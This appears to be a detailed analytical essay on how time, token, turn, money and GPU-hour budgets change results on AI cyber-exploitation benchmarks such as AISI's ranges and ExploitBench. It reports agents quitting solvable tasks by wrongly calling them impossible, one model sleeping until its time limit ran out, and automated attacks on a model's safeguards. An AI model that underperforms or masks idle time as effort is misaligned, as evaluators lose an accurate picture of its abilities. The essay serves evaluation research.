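In February 2026, AISI estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the 80% time horizon of the best models on its short tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

A fixed limit keeps the conditions the same for every model, but it can still change the trend. If it cut every model's horizon to a third, the doubling time would stay the same, since each horizon would still be the same multiple of the one before. The trend changes when the limit affects some models more than others. In the table below, the newer model's figures are AISI's estimates for the best models, and the older model's are invented.

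| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 min | 90 min |
| Newer model, one year later | 2 h | 14 h |
| Growth in a year | 4-fold | 9.3-fold |
| Doubling time | 6.0 months | 3.7 months |

The larger budget triples the older model's horizon but multiplies the newer one's by seven, so progress looks faster. AISI found an effect of about this size. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, but the conversion is rough because AISI fitted the two trends to different periods.

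A tight limit can also exaggerate progress, because it favours models that use fewer tokens. In the analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a short security task of average difficulty. If its total use fell by the same proportion, it could do in 2.5 million tokens what took the older model 10 million, and its measured horizon would rise even if it couldn't solve any new tasks. A generous limit removes most of this advantage. Since AISI's trend became steeper with the larger budget, the newer models' greater success on long attempts must have outweighed the loss of this advantage.

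AISI kept the low limit to compare models over time and because the best models would otherwise solve too many tasks for it to calculate a horizon. Even with that limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six. The suite has no harder tasks to show where either model would start to fail, so the upper ends of their estimates are very uncertain.

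AISI lists other weaknesses in the trend. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. The trend also depends on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them kept the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. All these checks used the same token limit, so that range doesn't include the effect of changing the budget.

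### Zero Energy

AISI has moved to harder networks because its short tasks are close to exhausted. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial network in 3 of 10. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a better-defended company network whose designers had not planted a route for the attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete the network in any run.

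Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A limit of either 50 million tokens or six hours would have turned at least half of its 12 successes into failures. A model that succeeded every time could thus have scored 50% or less, and the score would not have shown that the budget was the reason.

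AISI expects that larger budgets, a better harness or human guidance could improve the results further. But the test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and no security team was watching the network. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The models may have skipped some of the work as a result, and a corrected network could require more than 73 million tokens.

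## Should models get equal time, tokens, turns or money?

GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy network used a lot of time, tokens and money. An evaluator who limits only one of these lets the others vary, and a different model might do well under one limit and badly under another. The best limit depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

### Time

A time limit shows what an agent can achieve before a deadline, and security has real deadlines. When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can study it, and users stay exposed until they install it. If most users take a day, an agent that needs 15 hours to build an exploit threatens them, while one that needs 30 hours mostly doesn't. Defenders can't work out how long they have from counts of tokens or dollars. OpenAI expects AI to make attacks much faster and describes defenders as having a narrowing window to prepare.

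The problem with time budgets is that elapsed time depends on the provider's servers as well as the model. Lee and Brumley report in *Real exploitation is a ladder*, the website of their benchmark ExploitBench, that response times can vary tenfold with the time of day. In their paper, they also measured the average time each model took to reach each stage of an attack. The table gives these averages for all nine models at an early stage and for five of them at a much harder one.

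| Stage | Turns, lowest to highest average | Time, lowest to highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Running the flawed code | 32 to 144 (4.5-fold) | 3 min to 3 h 56 min (84-fold) |
| Controlling memory inside V8's sandbox | 139 to 192 (1.4-fold) | 60 min to 119 min (2-fold) |

Lee and Brumley conclude that turns are the fairer measure. Their figures support this less strongly at the harder stage, where average times differ only slightly more than turns do. Gemini 3.1 Pro also accounts for much of the 84-fold range, which falls to about 15-fold without it. The standard deviation of its times was twice the average, which suggests that a few extremely slow runs pulled the average up. GPT-5.5's times at the harder stage were just as erratic. A time limit may therefore be reasonably fair to most models on average and still cause one of them to fail a task because its provider was temporarily slow.

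Normalising time corrects for temporary slowdowns in a model's public service. It preserves the usual differences in speed between services, which is appropriate if the attackers and defenders in question use those services. But time matters less to an attacker with many targets. Someone with a hundred flaws to exploit can run a hundred agents at once, and is then limited more by cost than by time.

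### Hours and steps rank models differently

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 long computing tasks, such as repairing a data pipeline or reproducing a published experiment. Each attempt could last up to three hours of real time. Few of the tasks involve security, but nearly all the models used the same harness, which makes the effect of the time limit easier to see.

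The average step, meaning one round of model output and commands, took 23 seconds for MiniMax M3 and 141 seconds for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4. At those rates, MiniMax M3 can take about 470 steps in three hours, but hy4 can take only about 77. However, hy4 needed far fewer steps than MiniMax M3, with a median of 58 compared with 218 on the tasks each model solved. The median for GPT-5.6 Sol was 68.

Hy4 therefore looks more efficient than Sol in steps, but its median solve came after two hours. It finished fourth overall but would have finished ninth under a one-hour limit. At MiniMax M3's pace, 58 steps would take 22 minutes.

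However, the figure of 58 makes hy4 look better than it should. It covers only solved tasks, and hy4 usually ran out of time before step 80, so it leaves out any task that hy4 would have solved at step 150. Giving every model the same number of steps and counting the tasks solved is safer. Within 50 steps, GPT-6 Astra solved 22 tasks, Sol solved 14 and no other model solved more than 10. Within three hours, Astra solved 37 and Sol solved 32. Astra came first under both limits, but its lead over Sol was 57% under the step limit and 16% under the time limit.

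### Tokens

A token limit shows how much a model can do with a given amount of text. Another laboratory can apply the same limit on any server on any day, which is a large part of its appeal for repeated tests such as AISI's. It also shows differences in efficiency that a turn limit alone would hide. For example, OpenAI reports that Sol is competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing only about a third as many output tokens.

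But the amount of text and computation per token varies between models. A model whose tokeniser splits the same command into more pieces uses up its budget sooner. A larger model also does more arithmetic for each token, so two models with equal token budgets may use very different amounts of hardware.

Models can use similar numbers of tokens at very different costs. Li and colleagues estimated that GPT-6 Astra's 39.4 million tokens per task cost $397, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's 45.5 million cost $10. Astra's average price per token was about 45 times as high. Prices include profit, so this ratio doesn't directly measure computation, but a difference in computation per token probably explains a good part of it.

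The same estimate implies that output was well under 1% of Astra's 39.4 million tokens. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra and $50 per million output tokens, so the total would have cost $394 even if every token had been input. A cap on total tokens would therefore have mainly limited how often Astra could re-read its own history.

An evaluator can avoid that problem by capping only output, and can reduce the tokeniser problem by recounting every model's text with one tokeniser. Recounting doesn't work when a provider hides the model's reasoning and reports only its length. Neither measure corrects for differences in how much computation models use per token. These objections matter least when the models share a tokeniser and a size, such as when an evaluator compares two reasoning settings of one model.

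### Turns

A turn limit measures how far a model gets in a fixed number of exchanges with its environment. Lee and Brumley chose it for ExploitBench to keep providers' prices and server speeds out of the score.

ExploitBench gives the agent a version of V8 with one of 41 known flaws, along with the patch that repaired it. Unlike ExploitGym, it provides no triggering input, and it leaves V8's defences on. These include the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a flaw in V8 from exposing the rest of the program's memory. The benchmark grades 16 capabilities in five tiers:

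- running the flawed code
- triggering the flaw
- controlling memory inside the sandbox
- reading or changing memory outside it
- taking over the program's execution

A program does all the grading. It repeats each exploit test in three rounds with different memory layouts, so an attack that works only by luck earns no credit. The agent can submit any number of attempts and keeps credit for every capability it demonstrates. Each model has three runs at each flaw, with 300 turns per run and the same six tools.

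The researchers also tested a version in which the harness automatically prompts the model to keep working. It sends these prompts, which they call nudges, after 50 turns without a submission, when three-quarters of the turns have been used, and whenever the model stops early. With nudges, GPT-5.5 reached the third tier on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8, down from 16, partly because about three times as many of its runs ended in a service failure. Lee and Brumley use the version without nudges as their main result because a score with nudges also reflects how a model responds to instructions.

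Turn limits are an imprecise budget because turns have no standard size. Output per turn can differ threefold between models, so 300 turns could allow one model 150,000 tokens and another 450,000. The number of commands per turn can vary too. Lee and Brumley define a turn as including only one tool call, but they prompt models to issue independent commands together in a single response. If the harness counts responses, a model that does this runs more commands per turn. The harness does stop any command after 60 seconds, which limits how much computing one command can do.

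The choice of budget matters little if models rarely reach the limit, which seems to have been the case in May 2026. Mythos Preview's successful attacks took between 110 and 200 turns. The other models got stuck with widely varying numbers of turns left, so Lee and Brumley think reasoning limited them more than the budget did.

The turn limit has since become more important. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI built a harder version using 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026. On this version, Astra's code execution rate was 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's score an artefact of the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% under similar settings where Sol hit fewer limits. Astra's rate is about 7 times Sol's first score and 3.4 times its second. Even the second comparison may be unfair, because OpenAI reports no score for Astra under those settings.

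A turn limit removes the influence of servers and prices, but it still favours some ways of working over others. When OpenAI doubled the turn limit on the original ExploitBench, the gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed.

### Money

A money limit shows what a buyer gets for a given sum. Money is the natural unit for an attacker choosing between models, or for a company deciding how much of its software it can afford to test. It also works better than time, tokens or turns for comparing one attempt by an expensive model with several by a cheap one.

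ExploitBench has no money limit, but Lee and Brumley publish what each set of runs cost. Each row of the table covers 122 or 123 runs. The scores are averages out of 16, and reaching the top tier means controlling the program's execution.

| Model and harness | Nudges | Average score | Flaws with top tier reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, standard harness | Yes | 9.90 | 16 | $36,428 |
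| Mythos Preview, standard harness | No | 9.55 | 18 | $25,083 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Yes | 5.51 | 2 | $3,075 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | No | 4.30 | 1 | $1,255 |
| GPT-5.5, standard harness | Yes | 4.44 | 0 | $8,224 |
| GPT-5.5, standard harness | No | 3.76 | 1 | $6,322 |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* compares the first and third rows and describes GPT-5.5 as about twelve times cheaper. That ratio depends heavily on the harness. With both models in the standard harness, GPT-5.5 was only about four times cheaper. Switching to Codex, OpenAI's own harness, cut GPT-5.5's costs by more than half and raised its score. Mythos Preview's costs are also estimates, because the model had no ordinary public price.

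The article has two smaller errors. It describes the nudges as human hints, although the harness sends them automatically. It also says Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 flaws with nudges, but Cheng and colleagues give 21 as the combined total for the versions with and without nudges.

The Decoder suggests that OpenAI could close the gap in scores by spending more on computation. The three runs per flaw allow a rough test. In Codex with nudges, GPT-5.5 averaged 5.5 capabilities in a single run. Counting every capability it showed in at least one of three runs raises the average to about 6.6. If the average kept rising at the same rate with each doubling of runs, twelve runs would bring it to about 7.9. Twelve runs would cost about as much as a single run by Mythos Preview, which averages 9.9, so repeated attempts would close about half the gap for the same money. One long run might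 do better than twelve short ones, but ExploitBench has no data on that.

The obvious objection to money is that prices change for reasons unrelated to ability. When OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 family, it described the mid-sized model, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. A dollar limit set for GPT-5.5 would therefore have bought twice as much work of similar quality from Terra. Costs also depend on how requests reach the model. Lee and Brumley halved their costs, with no change in scores, by sending requests directly to providers instead of through an intermediary that didn't pass on cached text. The price of the same tokens also differs between subscriptions and pay-per-request access.

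Evaluators can deal with most of this by publishing the number of input, cached and output tokens, so that readers can apply current prices. A money budget also has an advantage over a time budget because it accounts for rising costs during a long attempt, where each step re-sends a longer history. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the third hour accounted for 51% of spending across all models but only 21% of solves. Their estimates ignore discounts for cached text, so the true increase in cost is smaller.

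The rising cost also changes the comparison between Astra and Sol. Over three hours, Astra, the most expensive model in the test, cost $397 per task and Sol cost $68. The first hour made up 18% of spending across all models. If that share holds for Astra, stopping it after one hour would cut its cost to about $71 per task. Astra solved 34 tasks in its first hour and Sol solved 32 in the full three hours, so the two would be about level for the same money.

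### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 under each unit

With two hours of normalised time each, GLM-5.3 leads Kimi K3 by 105 solves to 36 on ExploitGym, according to *GLM-5.3*. But Kimi K3's six-hour limit allowed about as many output tokens as GLM-5.3's two-hour limit. Under those limits, GLM-5.3 leads by 105 to 70.

That match assumes the tools take no time. The next table shows the most output tokens each model could write if tools take up some of the time in every attempt.

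| Tool time per attempt | GLM-5.3, two hours | Kimi K3, six hours | Kimi K3's extra allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 828,000 | 864,000 | 4% |
| 30 minutes | 621,000 | 792,000 | 28% |
| 60 minutes | 414,000 | 720,000 | 74% |

Tool time takes a larger share of GLM-5.3's two-hour attempt than of Kimi K3's six-hour one, so it always favours Kimi K3. If tools took 30 minutes of each attempt, Kimi K3 could write 28% more tokens than GLM-5.3, yet it solved 35 fewer tasks. To match GLM-5.3's token count exactly, Kimi K3 would have to stop at 621,000 tokens, after 4 hours and 49 minutes. It would have solved about 63 tasks by then if its solves rose by the same number with each doubling of the limit.

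GLM-5.3's lead therefore shrinks from 69 tasks at equal time to between 35 and 42 at roughly equal tokens. The difference in serving speed accounts for about 40–50% of the original lead, but chance would not easily produce even a gap of 35.

This result doesn't depend on whether 115 and 40 tokens per second were the right public speeds. Z.ai used those rates to apply its limits, so they set the maximum number of tokens each model could write. But Z.ai hasn't published how many tokens the models used. If Kimi K3 often stopped early, its extra allowance would have made little difference.

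The models can also be compared by turns and money. On ExploitBench, with 300 turns, Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, but it describes the test conditions only for its own model. Li and colleagues' figures imply that Kimi K3 costs about 2.2 times as much per token as GLM-5.3 on average. For the cost of GLM-5.3's 828,000 output tokens, Kimi K3 could therefore write about 384,000, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes at 40 tokens per second. It would have about 45 solves by then.

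| What both models get | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours of normalised time | 105 | 36 | 2.9 |
| About 830,000–860,000 output tokens | 105 | 70 | 1.5 |
| 300 turns (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 32.2% | 1.7 |
| Equal spending (rough estimate) | 105 | about 45 | 2.3 |

GLM-5.3 leads in every row, so the choice of unit changes the size of its advantage but not the order. The money row is the least reliable because its prices come from a benchmark with a different mix of input and output.

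GLM-5.3's advantage in exploitation doesn't extend to all long computing tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 solved 17 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 12, and Kimi K3 spent less model time per request (about 33 seconds, compared with 48). Z.ai says that late in training, GLM-5.3's security skills grew faster than the company expected, which is consistent with the model leading in exploitation but not in general computing.

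### Does speed belong to the capability?

If speed explains nearly half of GLM-5.3's lead, an evaluator has to decide whether to count that part of the lead. This decision matters more when a model runs on special hardware. On the Cerebras chips OpenAI announced for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model could write 5.4 million tokens in two hours, up to 14 times as many as at its standard speed of about 54 tokens per second.

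An evaluation of what a customer can do with Sol this month should count speed, because the customer buys the model and the service together. But the faster chips don't improve the model itself. OpenAI planned to offer the faster service only to selected customers at first, so a score from it would overstate what most people could do. A score from the standard service could become outdated as soon as OpenAI opened the faster one to everyone.

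The answer also depends on whether the evaluator cares about how many tasks a model can solve or how soon it solves them. An attempt that needs 300,000 tokens and 20 minutes of tool time would take 113 minutes at the standard speed and 27 minutes on the Cerebras chips. Both attempts would count as solves under a two-hour limit, but a defender racing to install a patch would have almost an hour and a half less against the faster one.

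For the strongest models, a long time limit may no longer affect the number of solves much. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and Sol on ExploitGym without the usual six-hour limit in September 2026, and says they are fast enough for the limit to have little impact. If so, faster chips would make the solves come sooner without adding many more, though they could still add a substantial number under a two-hour limit. Sol scored 30.3% in September, below its June score of 33.7%, but a shorter limit cannot explain the drop because only the June run had the six-hour limit.

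A model's speed depends partly on its design. A model that needs less computation per token will run faster on the same chips, and its developers deserve credit for that. But the speed of a public service also depends on the provider's choice of hardware and how many customers share it, so we can't tell from that speed alone how much is due to the model.

### GPU-hours

A hardware budget comes closer to separating a model's efficiency from its provider's service. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models. If two models get the same number of GPU-hours on the same type of chip, the more efficient one can do more work, and the providers' prices and queues have no effect. This budget suits questions about attackers who run a model on their own machines, where the provider's safeguards and usage limits don't apply.

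Different chips do different amounts of work in an hour, so chip-hours have to be converted to a common unit. OpenAI, for example, reports using more than 700,000 "A100-equivalent" GPU-hours on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. The common unit here is an hour on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The conversion is approximate, because a newer chip may be three times as fast at one kind of calculation and only twice as fast at another. Hours on Cerebras chips are even harder to convert because those chips have a very different design.

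How a server shares its chips among users also affects the count. In an invented example, a model runs on eight GPUs and needs 288,000 tokens per attempt.

| | Busy server | Fast server |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts running at once | 40 | 4 |
| Speed of each attempt (tokens per second) | 40 | 160 |
| Time per attempt | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| GPU-hours per attempt | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The fast server finishes each attempt in a quarter of the time but uses two and a half times as much hardware per attempt. Customers make a similar trade when they pay for a faster service, such as OpenAI's Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra, which costs twice the standard price for up to twice the speed. A GPU-hour budget therefore needs a stated number of simultaneous attempts, or an evaluator could make a model look better just by running more of them at once.

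Outsiders can't count GPU-hours for models such as Sol or Mythos Preview, because only the companies know which chips handled a request and how many customers shared them. They can count them for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, because Z.ai and Moonshot have published the weights. An evaluator could run both models on one cluster, with the same number of attempts at a time, and measure how much of GLM-5.3's speed advantage comes from the model.

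## Do agents use the time they are given?

A budget of hours, tokens or GPU-hours stops only an agent that is still working when the budget runs out. Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 14 minutes of its two hours on ExploitGym tasks. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro also often stopped early after judging the flaw unexploitable. They ran Opus 4.7 below its highest reasoning setting because it ended early so often, so the 14-minute average applies only to the setting they used.

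### Was the agent right to give up?

Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution, so the benchmark usually can't confirm that an agent was right to give up. But across all the runs, 239 tasks were each solved by at least one model, so an agent is wrong if it calls the flaw in any of those tasks unexploitable.

The published averages imply that Opus 4.7 stopped early on at least 123 tasks although an exploit existed. It solved 7 of the 239 tasks and failed the other 232. Its 898 attempts took about 12,900 minutes in total, enough for at most 107 full two-hour attempts, so on at least 125 of the failed tasks every attempt ended early. On two of those, the model may have broken in through another flaw, which leaves 123. Some of these could be refusals, but the researchers report refusals only for GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1.

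An agent that lacks the skill to build an exploit loses nothing by stopping early, even if it is wrong about the flaw. Another hour and three-quarters would only make the run more expensive. Opus 4.7's solves took 22 minutes on average, longer than its average failure, which suggests that it sometimes quit before doing as much work as a solve usually needed. To find out whether stopping early lost a solve, an evaluator has to make the agent continue.

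### Making agents continue

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, did this on ExploitBench with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. They raised the limit from 300 turns to 2,000. In one condition, a run ended when the model replied without calling a tool, usually to say that it had finished or was stuck. In the other, the harness responded to each such reply with a prompt to keep working, similar to ExploitBench's own prompts.

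| | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that the model itself ended, when allowed to | 119 of 123 | 114 of 123 |
| Average capabilities shown (out of 16), model may stop | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Average capabilities shown, model must continue | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Continued runs that gained something after the first stop | 53 of 116 | 22 of 41 |

About half of the first stops were therefore premature, because the model later showed a new capability in the same run. The benefit of continuing faded quickly, though. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, when 42% of its turns were further attempts to stop. Continuing also helped less on the 20 hardest tasks, the ones where Claude Mythos Preview had never achieved full code execution.

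The study also shows roughly how often models are wrong when they judge something impossible. When a run became too long for the model's memory, the model wrote itself a summary, and these summaries often declared a capability impossible. DeepSeek later achieved the capability in 10.6% of those cases and MiMo in 13.7%. The true error rates may be higher, because some of the capabilities the models never achieved may also have been possible. In comparable runs without such a declaration, the models achieved the capability about twice as often, but this may only be because models write "impossible" when they are already stuck.

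The stopping rule can change a ranking. On the 21 tasks where Mythos Preview had achieved code execution, MiMo covered 32% of the capabilities in three runs when it could stop and 53% when it had to continue. With a further change to how the harness handled the summaries, it covered 67%, more than the 59% that GPT-5.5 reached in ExploitBench's original test. GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns, so this doesn't show that MiMo is the better model. But if runs end the first time a model tries to stop, its score can be less than half of what it can achieve.

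Agents make bad stopping decisions partly because they judge difficulty poorly. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), a study of agents that probe systems for weaknesses, traces one class of failures to this problem. An agent that can't tell whether a path needs 3 steps or 30 may commit to it too early. It could also drop a path that needed only a few more steps.

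### A limit can matter without stopping anyone

The agents in these security tests seem to stop because of what they believe about the flaw. Research on other kinds of work shows that agents also stop because of what they know about the time limit. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose benchmark that doesn't test exploitation, tested models on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each task has a stated time limit of 4 to 18 hours, and scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimated ceiling.

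The researchers ran six models at seven shorter limits, from 1/128 to 1/2 of the full limit, with four attempts per task at each. They compared the results with eight attempts at the full limit. The table leaves out two of the shorter limits.

| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full | Share of the 1/4 limit used | Runs cut off at 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 86% | 0% |
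| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 72% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 99% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 68% | 2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 81% | 2% |

The two GPT models, Astra and Sol, work until the time limit. The two Claude models stop on their own after a fairly steady share of it, 82–88% for Fable 5.2 and 60–75% for Opus 5.5. Each time the limit doubles, the GPT models gain about five points, while the Claude models' gain grows from about two points at the shortest limits to about ten at the longest. Astra leads Fable 5.2 by about five points at the shortest limit but trails it by ten at the full limit. Opus 5.5 is 11 points behind Sol at a quarter of the full limit and level with it at the full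 limit.

The last column matters when interpreting time-out rates. The quarter limit cut off none of Opus 5.5's runs, yet its score nearly doubled when the limit rose to the full length. An evaluator who saw no time-outs might have concluded that the model had all the time it could use. In ExploitGym, the time limit interrupted 36% of GPT-5.5's attempts. If GPT-5.5 knew the limit and paced itself, a longer one could also have changed the results of some of the other 64%.

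Cole and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the same task and tools and changed only the time limit. With eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. No run reached either limit, and about four-fifths of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The rest took longer, so they may account for part of the gain. But Opus 5.5 also behaved differently in the runs that finished within four hours. Each aircraft run allowed twelve test flights, and Opus 5.5 used its twelfth after a median of 51 minutes under the four-hour limit and 79 minutes under the eight-hour one.

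On the same aircraft task, GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours whether the limit was eight hours or sixteen, and its score didn't change. Opus 5.5 worked for 2.5 hours with the eight-hour limit and 8.9 hours with the sixteen-hour limit. Changing the stated limit can therefore change the gap between two models even if neither runs out of time.

The size of these gains probably doesn't carry over to exploitation. OWE-Bench has no pass mark, so an agent can always improve its work. An exploitation agent is finished once it has the flag, and ExploitGym gives no credit for an unfinished attack. The effect on pacing is more likely to carry over, because an exploitation agent also has to decide how long to study a flaw before trying something. Kang and colleagues' results can't settle this, because they deliberately left the number of remaining turns out of their requests to continue.

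### One long run or two short ones?

If agents stop early or run out of ideas, an evaluator could split the time between several fresh attempts. Cole and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five of their tasks. Each model worked either once for the full time limit or twice for half of it. In the second case, it submitted whichever result scored better on the practice cases. Each model did 48 full-length runs and 48 pairs of half-length runs per task, for a total of 1,440 runs.

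A single full-length run scored 5.7 points higher than a run chosen from two half-length ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 7.2. One half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full-length one, and choosing between two recovered only 4.0 of those points. The full-length run's advantage was largest for training a language model, at 13 points. Two tasks were ties, and choosing between two half-length runs didn't win on any task.

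Exploitation suits short runs better than engineering does in one respect, because a flag shows at once which attack worked, while an engineering agent may pick the worse of its two results. The fairer comparison for exploitation is therefore between the long run and the better short run, as picked by the researchers in hindsight. The long run still won that comparison by 3.4 points.

Kang and colleagues' figures suggest the same for security. On the 21 easier tasks, a DeepSeek run that could end at any point covered about 22% of the capabilities, and three of these runs together covered 25%. A single run that had to continue covered 37%. It cost $3.36, compared with $0.21 for a short run, so the same money would have bought sixteen short runs. If coverage kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of the number of runs, sixteen short runs would cover about 30%, less than the single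 long run.

Fresh attempts could also help by letting an agent drop a mistaken belief. When DeepSeek restarted from a summary that described a capability as impossible, it tried to stop again after 66 turns on average, compared with 116 turns for other summaries. But wiping the history and keeping only the attack code that had already worked led to 5.2 capabilities on average, versus 6.0 when the agent kept the summary. The summaries seem to contain enough useful work to make up for their errors.

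None of this is a reason against a second attempt when the first one ends early. Opus 4.7 could have tried each ExploitGym task about eight times in the two hours it was allowed.

### Can agents keep time?

Pacing requires an agent to know how long its work takes. A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer the time from what it reads. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this skill on 222 tasks from 18 general-purpose benchmarks, including science questions, programming and office software. They removed each benchmark's own limit and asked agents to work for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours. In separate tests, they asked agents to predict how long a task would take and to estimate afterwards how long it had taken.

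| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following the request | 2.9-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Increase in running time when the request is 16 times longer | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |
| Typical error in predicting its own running time | 2.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.9-fold |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, however long it was asked to work. This seems to conflict with OWE-Bench, where Fable 5.2 used a steady share of every time limit. The type of task explains much of the difference. On the open-ended benchmarks in AgentTime, where there is always more to build or improve, Fable 5.1 worked about eight times as long when asked to work 16 times as long. On the other AgentTime benchmarks, it worked only about 1.6 times as long. Exploitation tasks fall between these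 types, because they have a definite end but an agent that hasn't reached it can always try something else.

The differences come mainly from the models. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's harness and Astra in Anthropic's, each model's response to the request changed only slightly. Changing the harness is therefore unlikely to make two models pace themselves alike.

Astra's closeness to its time limits also overstates how much it worked. Of the 158 runs whose records the researchers could classify, it issued a command to sleep until the time was up in 14 and re-checked earlier work in 74. Its longest time requests led to a higher score than its shortest on only 23% of all tasks. The share of a time limit that an agent uses is therefore a poor measure of effort. In ExploitGym, the average times would not distinguish an agent that slept through its last hour from one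 that spent the hour on a promising attack.

All three models estimated elapsed time fairly well afterwards, as long as they could see timestamps and command durations in their records. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical error rose from 7% to a factor of more than five, and the other two models were off by a factor of about 2.6. How accurately an agent estimates elapsed time therefore depends heavily on what information the harness and the container provide.

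### When the agent's clock and the limit disagree

Normalisation breaks the link between the time an agent can see and the time that counts. The clock in its container shows real time, while an evaluator who uses Z.ai's rule ends the attempt on rescaled time. If the test service is *k* times as fast as the public one and tools take *t* minutes, a two-hour normalised limit falls after this much real time:

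*t* + (120 − *t*) / *k*

Suppose an agent learns it has two hours and plans to finish after three-quarters of that time, as Opus 5.5 does at the longer limits. It watches the container's clock, so it aims to stop after 90 real minutes, 20 of which it spends running tools.

| Test speed relative to public speed | Real time at the normalised limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 70 min | The limit cuts the agent off 20 minutes before its planned finish |
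| The same | 120 min | The agent finishes as planned |
| Half as fast | 220 min | The agent stops after 55 normalised minutes, with 65 unused |

The fast server makes the agent too slow for its real deadline, and the slow server makes it give up time it could have used. Rescaling the results afterwards can't correct this, because the agent would have made different decisions at the public speed. A model that ignores the limit, as GLM-5.3 did on the aircraft task, would lose much less, so the mismatch could favour one model over another even if both ran on equally fast test servers.

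OpenAI's method avoids the mismatch during the run because it enforces the limit in real time and rescales later. But anyone who then drops the late solves to get a count for a normalised limit assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a shorter limit. Cole and colleagues found some support for this assumption on two tasks, where full-length runs were about as good halfway through as half-length runs were at the end. The assumption can fail, though, since Opus 5.5 used its test flights more slowly under a longer limit.

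Some benchmarks hide the limit from agents. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 long software tasks, gives agents between two and ten hours without telling them so. It follows an earlier benchmark, Terminal-Bench, while a similar one, FrontierSWE, states the limit. A hidden limit can't mislead agents about when their time will run out, but it also prevents them from saving time for a final check. In a sample of 526 failures in SWE-Marathon, 31% were time-outs and 8% were premature stops. Desai and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with the limit stated, so the effect of hiding it is unknown. For exploitation, Wang and colleagues describe their prompt as a concise account of the environment and the objective, so it is unclear whether their agents knew about the two-hour limit.

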